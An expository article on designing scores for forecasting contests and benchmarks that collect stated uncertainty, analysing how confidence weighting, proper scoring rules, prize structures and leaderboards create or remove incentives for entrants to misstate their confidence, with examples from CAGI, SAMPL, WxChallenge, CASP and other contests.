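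The ranking can be wrong even if everyone is honest. A second participant with a standard error of 3 on all ten questions would be less accurate than the first on two questions, equally accurate on one and more accurate on seven. Their expected squared error would be 9, against the first participant's average of 38.5. But their confidence-weighted error would also be 9, so they would rank behind the first participant, whose confidence-weighted error is 6.45. The logarithmic penalty ranks them more sensibly, giving the second participant 3.20 and the first 4.02.

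The problem gets worse if one answer is easy to look up, because a participant who gives that answer exactly and puts all the weight on it gets a weighted error of zero. It also gets worse if the questions use different units. An answer in trillions of dollars has a tiny numerical error, so everyone would put their weight on it, however little they knew about the subject.

### The effective sample size

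The usual way to express how unevenly a set of weights is spread is the effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

Ten equal weights give 10, and one dominant weight gives 1. The honest weights in the example give 1.55²/1.08, or about 2.2, so a ten-question benchmark behaves in some respects like a two-question one.

The formula assumes that squared errors are equally variable on every question. If that is true and participants' σs are unrelated to their real accuracy, the score is exactly as noisy as an average over 2.2 questions. If instead the σs are honest and the errors are normal, squared errors vary far more on the hard questions, but the small weights on those questions offset this, so the relative noise is the same as for ten equally difficult questions. Even then, 2.2 is a fair description of how narrow the test has become, since the two easiest questions carry 81% of the weight.

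### Leaving out the denominator

Without the division by Σwᵢ, the score is the average squared pull, which participants can lower by overstating their uncertainty. Multiplying every honest σ by 10 reduces the expected score from 1 to 0.01, and a large enough σ brings it as close to zero as the participant wants.

A measure with a similar weakness appeared in the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a series of contests in predicting the effects of genetic variants. *Performance of in silico tools for the evaluation of p16INK4a (CDKN2A) variants* (Carraro, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) describes a challenge about a protein that suppresses tumours. Entrants predicted how fast cells would multiply with each of ten variants of the protein, on a scale where 50% meant normal and 100% meant fully harmful. They could give a standard deviation with each prediction. One measure counted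 the predictions that did not differ significantly from the experimental result, given the standard deviations of both. A larger stated standard deviation makes a significant difference harder to find, so the prediction is more likely to be counted.

Only 14 of the 22 submissions included standard deviations, and five used the same value throughout. Because some values were missing and others very large, Carraro and colleagues recalculated the count with a standard deviation of 10% for everybody and used that version in the ranking, so entrants could not improve their rank by reporting a wide σ.

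### Aiming for an average of 1

Since honest σs give an average squared pull of about 1, an organiser might instead rank participants by how far their average is from 1. This stops them from gaining by overstating or understating every σ. But the ranking doesn't depend on how large the errors are, so a participant can do well with useless answers if the stated σs match the errors.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about silver estimates the deficit at a million million ounces, with a σ of the same size. In the units used earlier, both numbers are 1,000,000. The actual figure was 117.6, so the squared pull is 0.9998, and any plausible deficit would have given almost the same result. Ten answers like this would have an average squared pull about 0.0002 from the target of 1. An honest participant with normal errors would miss the target by 0.35 on average, because the mean of ten squared pulls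 varies by chance.

A less absurd strategy is to state the same σ for every question. In the ten-question example, a σ of 6.2 gives an expected average of exactly 1, although that σ is six times too large for the easiest question and much too small for the hardest.

The organisers of SAMPL, a series of blind contests in computational chemistry, have used a fuller check of this kind. *Blind prediction of cyclohexane–water distribution coefficients from the SAMPL5 challenge* (Bannan, Burley and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest with 53 small molecules and 76 submissions. Entrants predicted how each molecule would divide between water and cyclohexane, an oily solvent, and stated how far they expected to be from the experimental value. The organisers plotted the share of predictions that fell within various multiples of the stated uncertainty against the share expected for normally distributed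 errors, then fitted a line, whose slope they call the error slope. A slope above 1 means the entrant overstated the uncertainty, and a slope below 1 means the entrant understated it.

The silver trick would need one change to work here, because real errors should not all be exactly one σ in size. The entrant could choose absurd estimates whose errors vary in size as in a normal distribution. The slope would then look right even though the predictions were worthless. Bannan and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the slope next to the size of the errors, so a reader would notice at once that the predictions were absurd.

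### Confidence on a scale of the participant's choosing

Organisers can also ask participants to rate their confidence, say from 1 to 10, and use the ratings as weights. Limiting the scale reduces gaming a little. In the ten-question example, ratings that fall steadily from 10 on the easiest question to 1 on the hardest give an expected score of 22. Participants do best by rating the three easiest questions 10 and the other seven 1, which lowers the expected score to 13.8.

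It is hard to call either set of ratings dishonest, because a rating of 7 has no agreed meaning. Even a σ may not mean what the organiser assumes. Carraro and colleagues report in their supplement that one laboratory in the CAGI challenge said it had interpreted the standard deviations "in a non-statistical fashion". In one submission, it stated a σ of 0.01 for variants that its software scored as most damaging and 0.15 for those scored as harmless. With weights of 1/σ², a single variant of the first kind would have counted as much as 225 of the second. Another laboratory stated the typical error of its fitted models, which is closer to what a σ should be.

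Chemists face a similar ambiguity, because a simulation can give nearly the same answer every time and still be wrong. SAMPL5 therefore required two figures for each prediction, one for the variation between repeated calculations and one for the expected disagreement with experiment. Bannan and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which the variation was about 0.05 log units and the typical error about 1.4. If an organiser had weighted errors by the inverse square of the variation, a molecule with 0.05 would have counted four times as much as one with 0.10, although both figures are far smaller than the typical error.

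In *The SAMPL2 blind prediction challenge* (Geballe, Skillman and colleagues, 2010), every participant tried to predict their own errors, and most struggled. Ten years later, SAMPL7 again asked for both a prediction and its uncertainty, but *Evaluation of log P, pKa, and log D predictions from the SAMPL7 blind challenge* notes that entrants had historically paid little attention to the uncertainty. The paper selects the best methods using two measures of error and two of correlation, none of which uses the stated uncertainty. The six measures listed in *An overview of the SAMPL8 host–guest binding challenge* do not use it either.

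The CAGI and SAMPL organisers do not mention anyone misstating uncertainty to gain an advantage when they describe how they scored these contests. This is weak evidence that participants would behave well under confidence weighting, because the rankings did not reward misstating it. The case against the weighting is mathematical, and there is no recorded case of deliberate exploitation here to support it. The CAGI and SAMPL papers do show that many participants would supply poor weights without intending to cheat.

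### Adding the logarithm of σ²

The logarithmic penalty fixes both defects, but only if the organiser also removes the denominator. Adding the average of ln σ² to the normalised score would make matters worse, because dividing every σ by 100 leaves the normalised part unchanged and lowers the added term by 9.2. Participants could repeat this without limit.

Without the denominator, the penalty is the average of ln σ² + e²/σ², the proper score derived earlier. In the ten-question example, honest σs give an expected penalty of 4.02. Stating a σ of 1 on the easiest question and 1,000 on the rest raises it to 12.5, and dividing every honest σ by 100 raises it to about 9,994.

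The weighted error was meant to make confident answers count for more, and this penalty no longer does that. An organiser who wants that effect can use another proper score, such as the quadratic score, one of four that Fishkov and colleagues study. It is −2p(y) + ∫p(t)²dt, where p is the stated density and y the outcome. For an honest normal forecast its expected value is −0.28/σ, so a question with a σ of 1 contributes ten times as much as one with a σ of 10. In the example, the easiest question supplies 34% of the total. Claiming ignorance on the other nine worsens the total from −0.83 to −0.29, so participants have a reason to answer them properly. But the score changes with the units, and, as with the logarithmic score, the reward for near-certainty has no limit.

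### Limiting the weights

The organiser could also cap each question's share of the total weight. With a cap of 20%, the best policy is to put 20% on each of the five easiest questions, which gives an expected score of 11 however the other five are answered. Honest σs give 17.6 if the organiser redistributes the excess weight in proportion, so participants can still get a better expected score by misstating them. Lowering the cap forces participants to rely on more questions, but honesty stops being a disadvantage only at 10%, where every question counts equally and the stated σs no longer matter.

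A minimum σ is even less useful. If the minimum is 1, participants can still state 1 on the easiest question and 1,000 on the others.

Publishing each participant's effective sample size would expose anyone who relied on a single question, but using it as an entry requirement would be a mistake. If the organiser required at least 5, the honest participant in the example would fail with 2.2, while a strategic participant could pass by spreading tapered weights over the six easiest questions, and could expect a score of 9.7. The effective sample size is more useful as a warning to readers, especially next to the unweighted squared error.

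### Weights set by the organiser

Organisers can remove the incentive by setting the weights before anyone answers. The weighted sum of squared errors is then proper, like squared error. To stop the hardest questions from dominating the score, organisers might weight each question by 1/s², where s is the typical error of a simple reference method.

Those weights still reflect a judgement about which questions matter. If s runs from 1 to 10, the participant with a standard error of 3 on every question would again score 9 and rank behind the one who scores 6.45. But now the organiser has chosen to favour the easy questions, and participants cannot change the weights.

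With fixed weights, a participant's stated confidence doesn't affect the score, but an organiser may want to reward participants for knowing which of their answers are reliable. One compromise is to fix a list of weights and use each participant's confidence only to determine which question gets which weight. For example, the organiser could calculate the average squared error on a participant's most confident answer, then on the two most confident, and so on up to all ten, and average the ten results. Fishkov and colleagues use a related test called selective prediction, in which a model answers only the questions it is most confident about.

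This rule gives 29% of the weight to the answer the participant ranks first and 1% to the one ranked last. Because the weights fall steadily, the participant does best by ranking the questions in their true order of expected squared error, which gives a score of 15.75 in the example. Exaggerating the differences between σs does not change the score, and every answer still counts. The participant with a standard error of 3 on every question scores 9 and now comes first. The rule does not test whether the σs are the right size, so an organiser would need to check that separately.

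### A fixed budget of confidence

Giving everyone the same total confidence to curb exaggeration, such as 100 points across all the questions, has no effect on the weighted error. Dividing by Σwᵢ already makes only the shares matter, so the best policy is to put all 100 points on the easiest question.

A budget can make even a proper score reward participants for misstating their confidence. Suppose the organiser uses the logarithmic penalty but also fixes the sum of 1/σ² for every participant. The best σ² to state on each question is then the honest σ² plus the same constant, which is zero only if the participant's honest total matches the budget. If the budget is half that total, the participant in the example scores best by stating a σ of about 1.7 on the easiest question, where the honest σ is 1, and 10.1 on the hardest, where it is 10.

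Budgets make more sense when participants divide them among the possible outcomes of a single question, because those probabilities must add up to 100%. In *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal*, Lawson (2025) proposes adding two optional games of this kind to WxChallenge, a competition where students and professionals across the United States forecast the temperature, wind and rain in a chosen city. Players currently give single values, but in the new games they would distribute 100 confidence credits. The *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* rejected the paper after mixed reviews, and Lawson has withdrawn it to rework the method.

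In the first game, players divide their credits between "over" and "under" for a threshold taken from that morning's computer forecasts, such as the median predicted maximum temperature. If a player puts a share f on the side that occurs, and the computer forecasts gave that side a probability b, the player receives

log₂(f/b)

bits, and higher is better. This payoff is proper. The player cannot change b, and a player who believes that "over" has probability p gets the best expected payoff by setting f equal to p. With a median threshold and a 70% belief, staking 70 credits gives an expected gain of 0.12 bits. Staking 90 gives an expected loss of 0.10, and staking 99 a loss of 1.00.

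The second game divides a quantity such as rainfall into ten ranges, or bins, each with a baseline probability of about 10%. As printed, its formula adds log₂(f/b) for the bin that occurs and subtracts the same expression for each of the other nine. If the player thinks that bin k has probability pₖ, the expected score is

Σ(2pₖ − 1) log₂(fₖ/bₖ).

The multiplier 2pₖ − 1 is negative for every bin with less than a 50% chance, so the player can gain by taking credits away from such a bin, even if it is quite likely to occur. The best policy is to leave the minimum on nine bins and put the remaining credits on the most likely one.

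A player who knows no more than the baseline and must put at least one credit in each bin would honestly put ten in each, which scores zero whatever happens. Putting 91 credits in one bin and one in each of the others scores 33.1 bits if the 91-credit bin occurs. If it doesn't, the player still scores 20.1 bits, because eight of the nine one-credit bins don't occur either, and each of those earns a reward.

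Lawson could correct the game by scoring only the bin that occurs, as in the first game. The player with 91 credits in one bin would then expect to lose 2.7 bits, while the honest choice would still score zero. Lawson could instead apply the first game's scoring rule at each of the nine boundaries between bins. This would also be proper, and players would lose less when the rainfall landed just outside the bin they favoured.

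## Why honest intervals can lose a competition even under a proper score

A proper score rewards honest intervals on average, but when a contest gives its only prize to the top scorer, entrants do best by maximizing their chance of finishing first. They can sometimes raise that chance by reporting intervals that score worse on average but whose scores vary more.

### Halving every σ

Suppose two entrants submit the same estimates, with normal errors, and the organiser ranks them by log density. One states an honest σ on every question and the other halves it. If z is the error divided by the honest σ, the exaggerator gains

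ln 2 − 1.5z²

on the honest rival. The exaggerator expects to lose 0.81 per question, as calculated earlier, but the expression is positive whenever z is between −0.68 and 0.68, which happens about half the time. Over several questions, the exaggerator wins if the average z² is below 0.46.

| Independent questions | Chance that the halved σs win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 8.5% |
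| 20 | 2.0% |

Even on a single question, halving σ here barely improves on the 50% chance an honest entrant would have if a coin toss broke a tie with an honest rival who had the same estimates. Understating σ by just 1% works better. It beats the honest rival 68% of the time on one question and 55% on ten, because z² is usually below its average and only occasionally far above it, but the advantage is gone by 100 questions.

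Different entrants could plausibly submit identical estimates. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) notes that entrants on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, can start from code that someone else has published.

A larger field makes exaggeration more attractive. If 99 honest rivals share the exaggerator's estimates, they all tie, so the chances in the table stay the same. But an honest entrant in the exaggerator's place would win only 1% of the time. Halving σ therefore improves the chance of winning in contests of up to about 25 questions.

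If the 100 entrants make independent errors instead, the one who halves every σ finishes first about 44% of the time on one question, 5.5% on ten and 1.6% on twenty. Stating two thirds of the honest σ, rather than half, raises the chance on ten questions to almost 9%. Honest entrants do badly because they need an unusually good score to beat the luckiest of 99 rivals.

Adding questions protects honest entrants only if the errors are independent. Suppose every answer depends on the same exchange rate, so that z is the same for all of them. The contest then has in effect one question, and an entrant who halves every σ beats an honest rival with the same estimates half the time, however many questions the organiser adds. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the exaggerator's chance of winning on ten questions rises from 8.5% to about 22%. On a hundred questions in five independent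 groups, with the same z throughout each group, the chance is 20%. It would be about one in a million if all hundred questions were independent.

### Extreme forecasts and cautious ones

Researchers have mostly studied this problem with probabilities for yes-or-no events. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) builds on Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 analysis of two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating each other. Such forecasters typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. For example, suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and knows that a rival will report 90%. Reporting 80% would beat the rival only if the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster would expect a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% would raise that chance to 80%, because it wins if the event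 happens.

Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict a college basketball tournament, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Entrants can also gain by moving their estimates. Suppose three entrants know that a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly answer 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one instead answers slightly below 0.5, that entrant wins whenever the value is below their answer, which is almost half the time.

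A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this for a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and faces rivals who know nothing and forecast 50%. However many events there are, the informed forecaster can improve their chance of winning by moving their forecasts towards 50%. This contradicts the common belief that honest forecasting becomes the best strategy in a long enough contest.

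Moving reports toward 50% can have a negligible effect on a forecaster's chance of winning. If the true probabilities are all 10% or 90%, an honest forecaster beats a rival who always says 50% in 99.92% of 32-event contests, so caution can add less than 0.1 percentage points. Caution helps more when the informed forecaster's advantage is small. If the true probabilities are 40% or 60% and there are 50 events, an honest forecaster wins 77% of the time. Reporting 45% or 55% raises that to 84%, and reporting 49% or 51% raises it to 90%, because the forecaster then only needs to be on the right side of 50% in more than half of the events.

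Monroe and colleagues also show that two closely matched forecasters will be roughly honest if each is unsure what the other will report. This result holds only if both have a realistic chance of winning, which becomes less likely as questions accumulate and the better forecaster pulls ahead. Monroe and colleagues expect the incentive to exaggerate to return with more than two strong entrants, since each then has to beat the best of the others.

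### Why the best forecaster may lose when everyone is honest

Luck can decide a large contest even if nobody games it. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 yes-or-no questions and 300 contestants. The contestants' typical errors in estimating the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, the one whose typical error was 5 points smaller won about three quarters of the time. But the winner of the full tournament was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won.

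The best contestants all give nearly the right probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants score worse on average, but their errors vary, and a few are lucky enough to err mostly in the direction of what happened. For example, if every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster always has a total penalty of 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, so among hundreds of such contestants, at least one almost certainly will.

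The result depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters, and less accurate rivals whose errors are independent. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, better forecasters again won more often than worse ones, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. He acknowledges that real contestants see much of the same evidence and so tend to err in the same direction.

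### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their alternative is a lottery. Each of n entrants first receives a score R between 0 and 1 from a proper rule, with higher being better, and then wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n)(R − average score of the others).

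These probabilities add up to 1. Entrants cannot change their rivals' scores, so they have the best chance of winning when they maximise their own expected score, which they do by reporting honestly.

The drawback is that the best entrant usually loses, because their chance of winning is at most 2/n, or 2% with 100 entrants. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent and entrants believe that they are, honest reporting is still the best strategy, and the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

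The lotteries can need a very large number of questions to pick a good forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that with n entrants, the number needed grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for choosing the top scorer among honest entrants. Suppose an organiser with 100 entrants wants a 95% chance that the winner's mean squared error in probability is within 0.1 of the best. By the paper's formulas, about 1,500 questions are enough for the ordinary contest and about 444,000 for the lotteries. These are upper bounds, so fewer may be enough in practice. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

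A proposed compromise also chooses the winner at random, but with chances that depend smoothly on total scores. Entrants then do best by reporting something close to their beliefs, and the number of questions needed again grows only with log n.

The lotteries also restrict the choice of score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly truthful contest can always give better forecasters a higher chance of winning if "better" means a better expected logarithmic score, because that score is unbounded. An organiser who collects a σ for each estimate could use the CRPS instead if the outcomes lie within a known range, although entrants could then clip their forecasts to that range.

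### Scoring forecasters against the best of their peers

*WOMAC*, a 2025 paper by Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, proposes a way to reduce the role of luck while keeping the winner deterministic. Each forecast is compared with the average answer of the other forecasters who were most accurate on the actual outcomes, instead of with the outcome itself. If a strong forecaster gives an event a 6% chance, the best peers average 4%, and the event happens, the forecast scores badly against the outcome but well against the peers' average.

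They tested the method on two sets of forecasts of yes-or-no events. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions. The other came from a US government forecasting programme, with 304 people and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone by both methods, and checked which scores better predicted accuracy on ten other questions. The new scores were the better predictor on both data sets, and averaging roughly the top 5% of peers worked best.

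This is good evidence that the method identifies skill from fewer questions, but it doesn't show whether the method encourages honesty, because Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the participants entered under other rules. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium under certain conditions when estimates are scored against the underlying truth, such as an event's real probability, but they don't prove this for their own method. A forecaster who knows something that the best peers have missed would also lose points for using it.

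The proof concerns single estimates and squared error, so it does not remove the incentive to understate σ. In the two-entrant example, the organiser knows every true value exactly, so the luck comes from the entrants' own errors, and the entrant who halves their σs still wins half the time on one question.

### Rules that make a proper score improper

Organisers can also make a proper score improper through the rules they add to it. Good Judgment Open and other sites that run on Cultivate Labs software let forecasters update a probability while a question is open, then average the daily Brier scores. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that this averaging is improper, because it covers only the days until the question closes.

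In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer "no". A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, zero has an expected penalty of

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore does best by reporting 74%. In another case, Sempere and Lawsen say that someone who believes 1% should report 99.86%, but their formula gives about 88%.

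Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length makes the score proper. The company Good Judgment said that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during an earlier government tournament, where other participants voted against correcting it. The same problem would affect intervals for the date of an event, because the question closes early if the event happens early.

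Letting participants choose their questions also gives them an incentive to skip uncertain ones. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any event whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because answering would worsen their expected average. Requiring an answer to every question solves this. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest filling in each skipped question with the median of everyone's forecasts.

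#### Scores that depend on other entrants

Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which treats each model's probability as a bet. If a model gives an earthquake probability p and the average probability across all models is m, the model receives p/m − 1 if the earthquake happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 if it does not. Higher scores are better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that the score is proper when two models compete directly but improper with three or more.

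Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1% and three models forecast 0%, 0.1% and 0.3%. Their average is 0.133%, which is too high, so any model below it has a positive expected reward. The model that forecasts 0% has an expected reward of 0.00033, four times that of the model with exactly the right probability. Forecasting 0% also gives the highest expected reward even when each model competes separately against a reference model that forecasts 0.4%.

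The lottery formula also compares entrants with one another, but it subtracts the rivals' scores, whereas the gambling score divides by an average that includes the entrant's own forecast and affects the score differently depending on the outcome. The difference matters for prize money too. Suppose two entrants share a fixed prize in proportion to their scores, where each score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. If one always says 50%, the other maximizes their expected winnings by reporting about 79% when they believe 90%. Under the lottery formula, their best report would be 90%.

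#### Missing answers and average ranks

*Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a university course in which students predicted a share index, temperature and wind speed. The main score was a proper score for quantiles. Students who failed to submit a forecast received 1.01 times the worst average score of any participant for that target. If an organiser calculates this substitute score separately for each week, skipping helps only someone who expects to do worse than everybody else. If the substitute is an average over many weeks, entrants can gain by skipping the weeks when large errors are likely.

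The organisers ranked students separately for each of 15 combinations of target and time horizon, then averaged the ranks. This avoids adding degrees to kilometres per hour, but a rank does not show how large a win or loss was. In the two-entrant example, suppose ten questions each count as a separate target. The entrant who halves every σ wins about half of them and so has an even chance of winning overall. If the organiser added up the scores instead, that chance would be 8.5%, because this entrant's losses are larger than the wins.

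The course reduced this problem by ranking participants by their average score over 13 or 14 weeks. Adding up skill scores instead gave very similar results. Bracher and colleagues chose their method for practical reasons, because they found no clear guidance in the research for a contest this complicated.

#### Repeated submissions

An honest entrant can use a public leaderboard, as Ariel entrants could, to find the best single factor by which to multiply every σ. On average, this raises the total log density on the public questions by about 0.5 and lowers it by about 0.5 on an equal number of new questions. These amounts hardly depend on the number of questions, so the effect on an average score is small in a large contest.

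A precise leaderboard can reveal much more. An entrant who changes one estimate by a known amount can calculate the original error, and so the true value, from the change in score, then repeat this for every question. Escalante and colleagues describe the Ladder, a technique that limits overfitting by reporting scores in coarse steps. Coarse steps alone would not stop this trick under the logarithmic score, because the entrant can magnify the change by stating a tiny σ on that question. The organiser would also have to withhold any score that did not improve on the entrant's previous best.

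They recommend choosing the winner from a single final submission on a new, hidden test set. Both conditions matter. If an entrant could make two final submissions and count the better one, they could state every σ 1% too small in one and 1% too large in the other. On ten questions, one of the two would beat an honest rival with the same estimates about 98% of the time, because both lose only if the average z² is between roughly 0.99 and 1.01.

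### Prizes and reputation

A hidden test set prevents entrants from tuning to the answers, but they may still know from the public leaderboard whether they are ahead or behind. This gives those behind a reason to exaggerate and those far ahead a reason to be cautious. Monroe and colleagues therefore suggest revealing less on the leaderboard.

Paying every entrant according to their own proper score removes the incentive to gamble for first place, at least for entrants who want to maximise their expected payment. The scheme needs a limit on the worst score, unless entrants are willing to pay fines. Organisers also have practical reasons to prefer one large prize, such as publicity and fewer payments. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix Prize would have attracted as much attention without the chance to win a million dollars.

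In a tournament with few questions, even a perfect forecaster can improve their chance of a top finish by misreporting. Sempere and Lawsen simulated such a forecaster in a five-question tournament with 30 other participants, under the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when changing the stated standard deviation on two questions. The benefit of distorting the forecast on a single question became much smaller once the tournament had more than about ten questions.

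Forecasters who care about their reputation may be more honest when other people will use their forecasts and check the coverage. Coverage was close to the target in the Weak Lensing challenge, but exaggeration would also have lost points there, so this does not show that reputation kept entrants honest.

Reputation can also encourage gambling. Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of participants on its public site, so a high rank has value beyond any prize. Forecasters who enter many contests can advertise their wins and leave out their failures. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous for this reason, although organisers might then have to offer larger cash prizes.

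## Why a benchmark may leave stated confidence out of the ranking

If an organiser ranks participants on their estimates alone, nobody can move up by misstating an interval or a σ. The organiser can still collect and publish stated confidence, or choose not to ask for it.

The case for ignoring stated confidence is strongest where participants would otherwise choose their own weights, because they could put nearly all the weight on one easy question. It is weaker where the alternative is a proper score. Under such a score, an entrant who halves every σ has almost no chance of winning if there are several hundred independent questions. Ignoring confidence also doesn't prevent all gaming, since entrants who care only about first place can still move their estimates away from their rivals'. Organisers therefore need reasons beyond preventing gaming, and some have published theirs.

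### What participants mean by an error bar

The Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee advises on proficiency tests, in which laboratories measure the same material and an organiser compares their results with an accepted value. It recommends that organisers not calculate scores from the uncertainties that laboratories submit, because organisers would have "no control over whether the uncertainties were appropriate" and so could attach no meaning to the scores. A laboratory may also need different precision for different customers, so the committee prefers that laboratories calculate such scores themselves.

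Some organisers make the problem worse by asking for uncertainty in vague terms. ARCUS's *2014 June Call for Sea Ice Outlook Contributions* (2014) invited forecasts of Arctic sea ice and asked contributors to add, if possible, any estimates of past skill and of "probability/uncertainty". One contributor could give a standard deviation, another a range and a third the spread of several model runs, and organisers could not rank these as if they were the same measure.

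Stating a level does not fully solve this. Bhatt's *2021 Post-Season Sea Ice Outlook Report* describes a related experiment in which forecasters predicted where drifting buoys would be. Their 90% regions contained the buoys only 52% of the time on average. The report attributes this to error that the spread of the model runs does not capture. A forecaster who reports that spread may describe the model correctly, but the model can be wrong in ways that all its runs share.

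A better definition of confidence can let a benchmark keep asking for it. CASP, a long-running series of blind contests in predicting the shapes of proteins, used to ask participants how far each atom would be from its true position. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, explain that this error depends on how the assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one. The assessors also divided proteins into rigid pieces after the predictions were in, so participants could not know exactly which error to predict. Since the fifteenth contest, CASP has instead asked them to predict LDDT, a score that measures how well the distances between nearby atoms match the experiment and depends much less on the assessors' choices.

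### Accurate experts and calibrated experts

Experts often misjudge their uncertainty even when the question is precise. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examines 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for quantities from their own fields whose true values are known. Far more than the expected 10% of true values fell below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile.

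The paper includes the full results of one study, in which 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 questions. Their 90% intervals contained the truth between 54% and 60% of the time, depending on how one counts 19 values on the edge of an interval. The experts also tended to miss the same questions. On one, at least 14 of the 20 gave intervals entirely below the truth. Differences between questions explain 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explain less than 2%. Replacing a few questions could therefore change everyone's coverage considerably, though it might change their ranking less.

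Across the 49 studies, the experts with the most accurate medians were only slightly better calibrated than the rest, with a rank correlation of −0.25 between percentage error and calibration score. Nane and Cooke also looked at the expert with the smallest average percentage error in each study. In half of the studies, a perfectly calibrated expert would score as badly on calibration as that expert no more than about 2% of the time.

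One objection to a combined score is that it doesn't show why somebody won. Suppose one participant has a typical error of 1 and correctly states a σ of 1, while another has a typical error of 0.7 but states a σ of 0.425. Both have an expected logarithmic penalty of 1.00. The second participant is the better choice for someone who needs the best estimate, but the first is better for someone who will rely on the stated intervals, because the second participant's 90% intervals contain the truth only 68% of the time.

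The organiser can deal with this by publishing the average squared error and the average squared pull next to the score, much as the Ariel organisers do with squared error. The second participant's average squared pull would be 2.7, so multiplying every σ by about 1.6 would correct the fault. With these components published, the objection is only a weak reason to drop confidence from the ranking.

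### Small tests, mixed units and plain errors

Nane and Cooke's studies used between 7 and 21 test questions, most often ten, which is enough to detect only large differences in calibration. Suppose one expert's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only 70%. On ten independent questions, the worse expert gets at least as many hits as the better one 19% of the time.

But accuracy scores are also noisy on a small test. Suppose two participants' errors are normally distributed, and one's are typically 50% larger than the other's. On ten questions, the less accurate participant will still have the lower squared error about 11% of the time. An organiser who distrusts calibration figures from ten questions should therefore be wary of the accuracy ranking too.

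Across the 49 studies, differences between experts were detectable despite the noise. Nane and Cooke randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the experts in a study, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from a mix of real ones, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the differences had been pure luck, the best real calibration score in a study would have beaten the typical best score after shuffling about half the time. It did so in 36 of the 49 studies. The result for the smallest percentage error was similar, at 38 of 49.

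Another common complaint is that scores in different units are hard to combine. Lawson reports that this was part of the reason earlier attempts to add probabilities to WxChallenge, the American weather forecasting contest, failed. But the contest has the same problem without probabilities. Forecasters get one penalty point for each degree Fahrenheit of error and half a point for each knot of wind error, so one degree counts as much as two knots. Rain has its own scale, from 0.4 points per hundredth of an inch for light falls down to 0.1 for heavy ones. Organisers have to make such choices whenever they add up plain errors in different units. The logarithmic score makes this easier, because its rankings do not depend on the units.

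A plain error has the advantage of being easy to explain. Lawson says the earlier attempts also failed because it is difficult to make probability forecasts accessible to everyone. Organisers of proficiency tests commonly use the z score, which is the laboratory's error divided by a standard deviation fixed by the organiser. *z-Scores and other scores in chemical proficiency testing* describes it as a deliberately transparent measure that suits many kinds of test. Scores for uncertainty can be much harder to interpret. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* compares several of them on chemical data and finds that the logarithmic score could not be interpreted until the researchers simulated what a good value would be. Ease of interpretation matters a great deal for a student contest, but less for a benchmark whose readers are statisticians.

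### Confidence that organisers collected but did not rank

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once required every participant in a contest to state their confidence but left it out of all the official results. NIST's *Task Description for English Slot Filling at TAC-KBP 2014* (2014) describes the contest, in which programs searched documents for facts such as a person's employer or place of birth. Every answer needed a confidence score above 0 and no higher than 1. NIST said it collected the scores "to promote research into probabilistic knowledge bases and confidence estimation", but did not explain why it left them out of the official measures.

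Confidence could still matter under the rules. NIST reserved the right to grade only the top-ranked answers in each submission if it received too many, and it ranked answers by confidence for its unofficial measures. A program that gave its doubtful answers high confidence could then have pushed its good ones out of the graded set.

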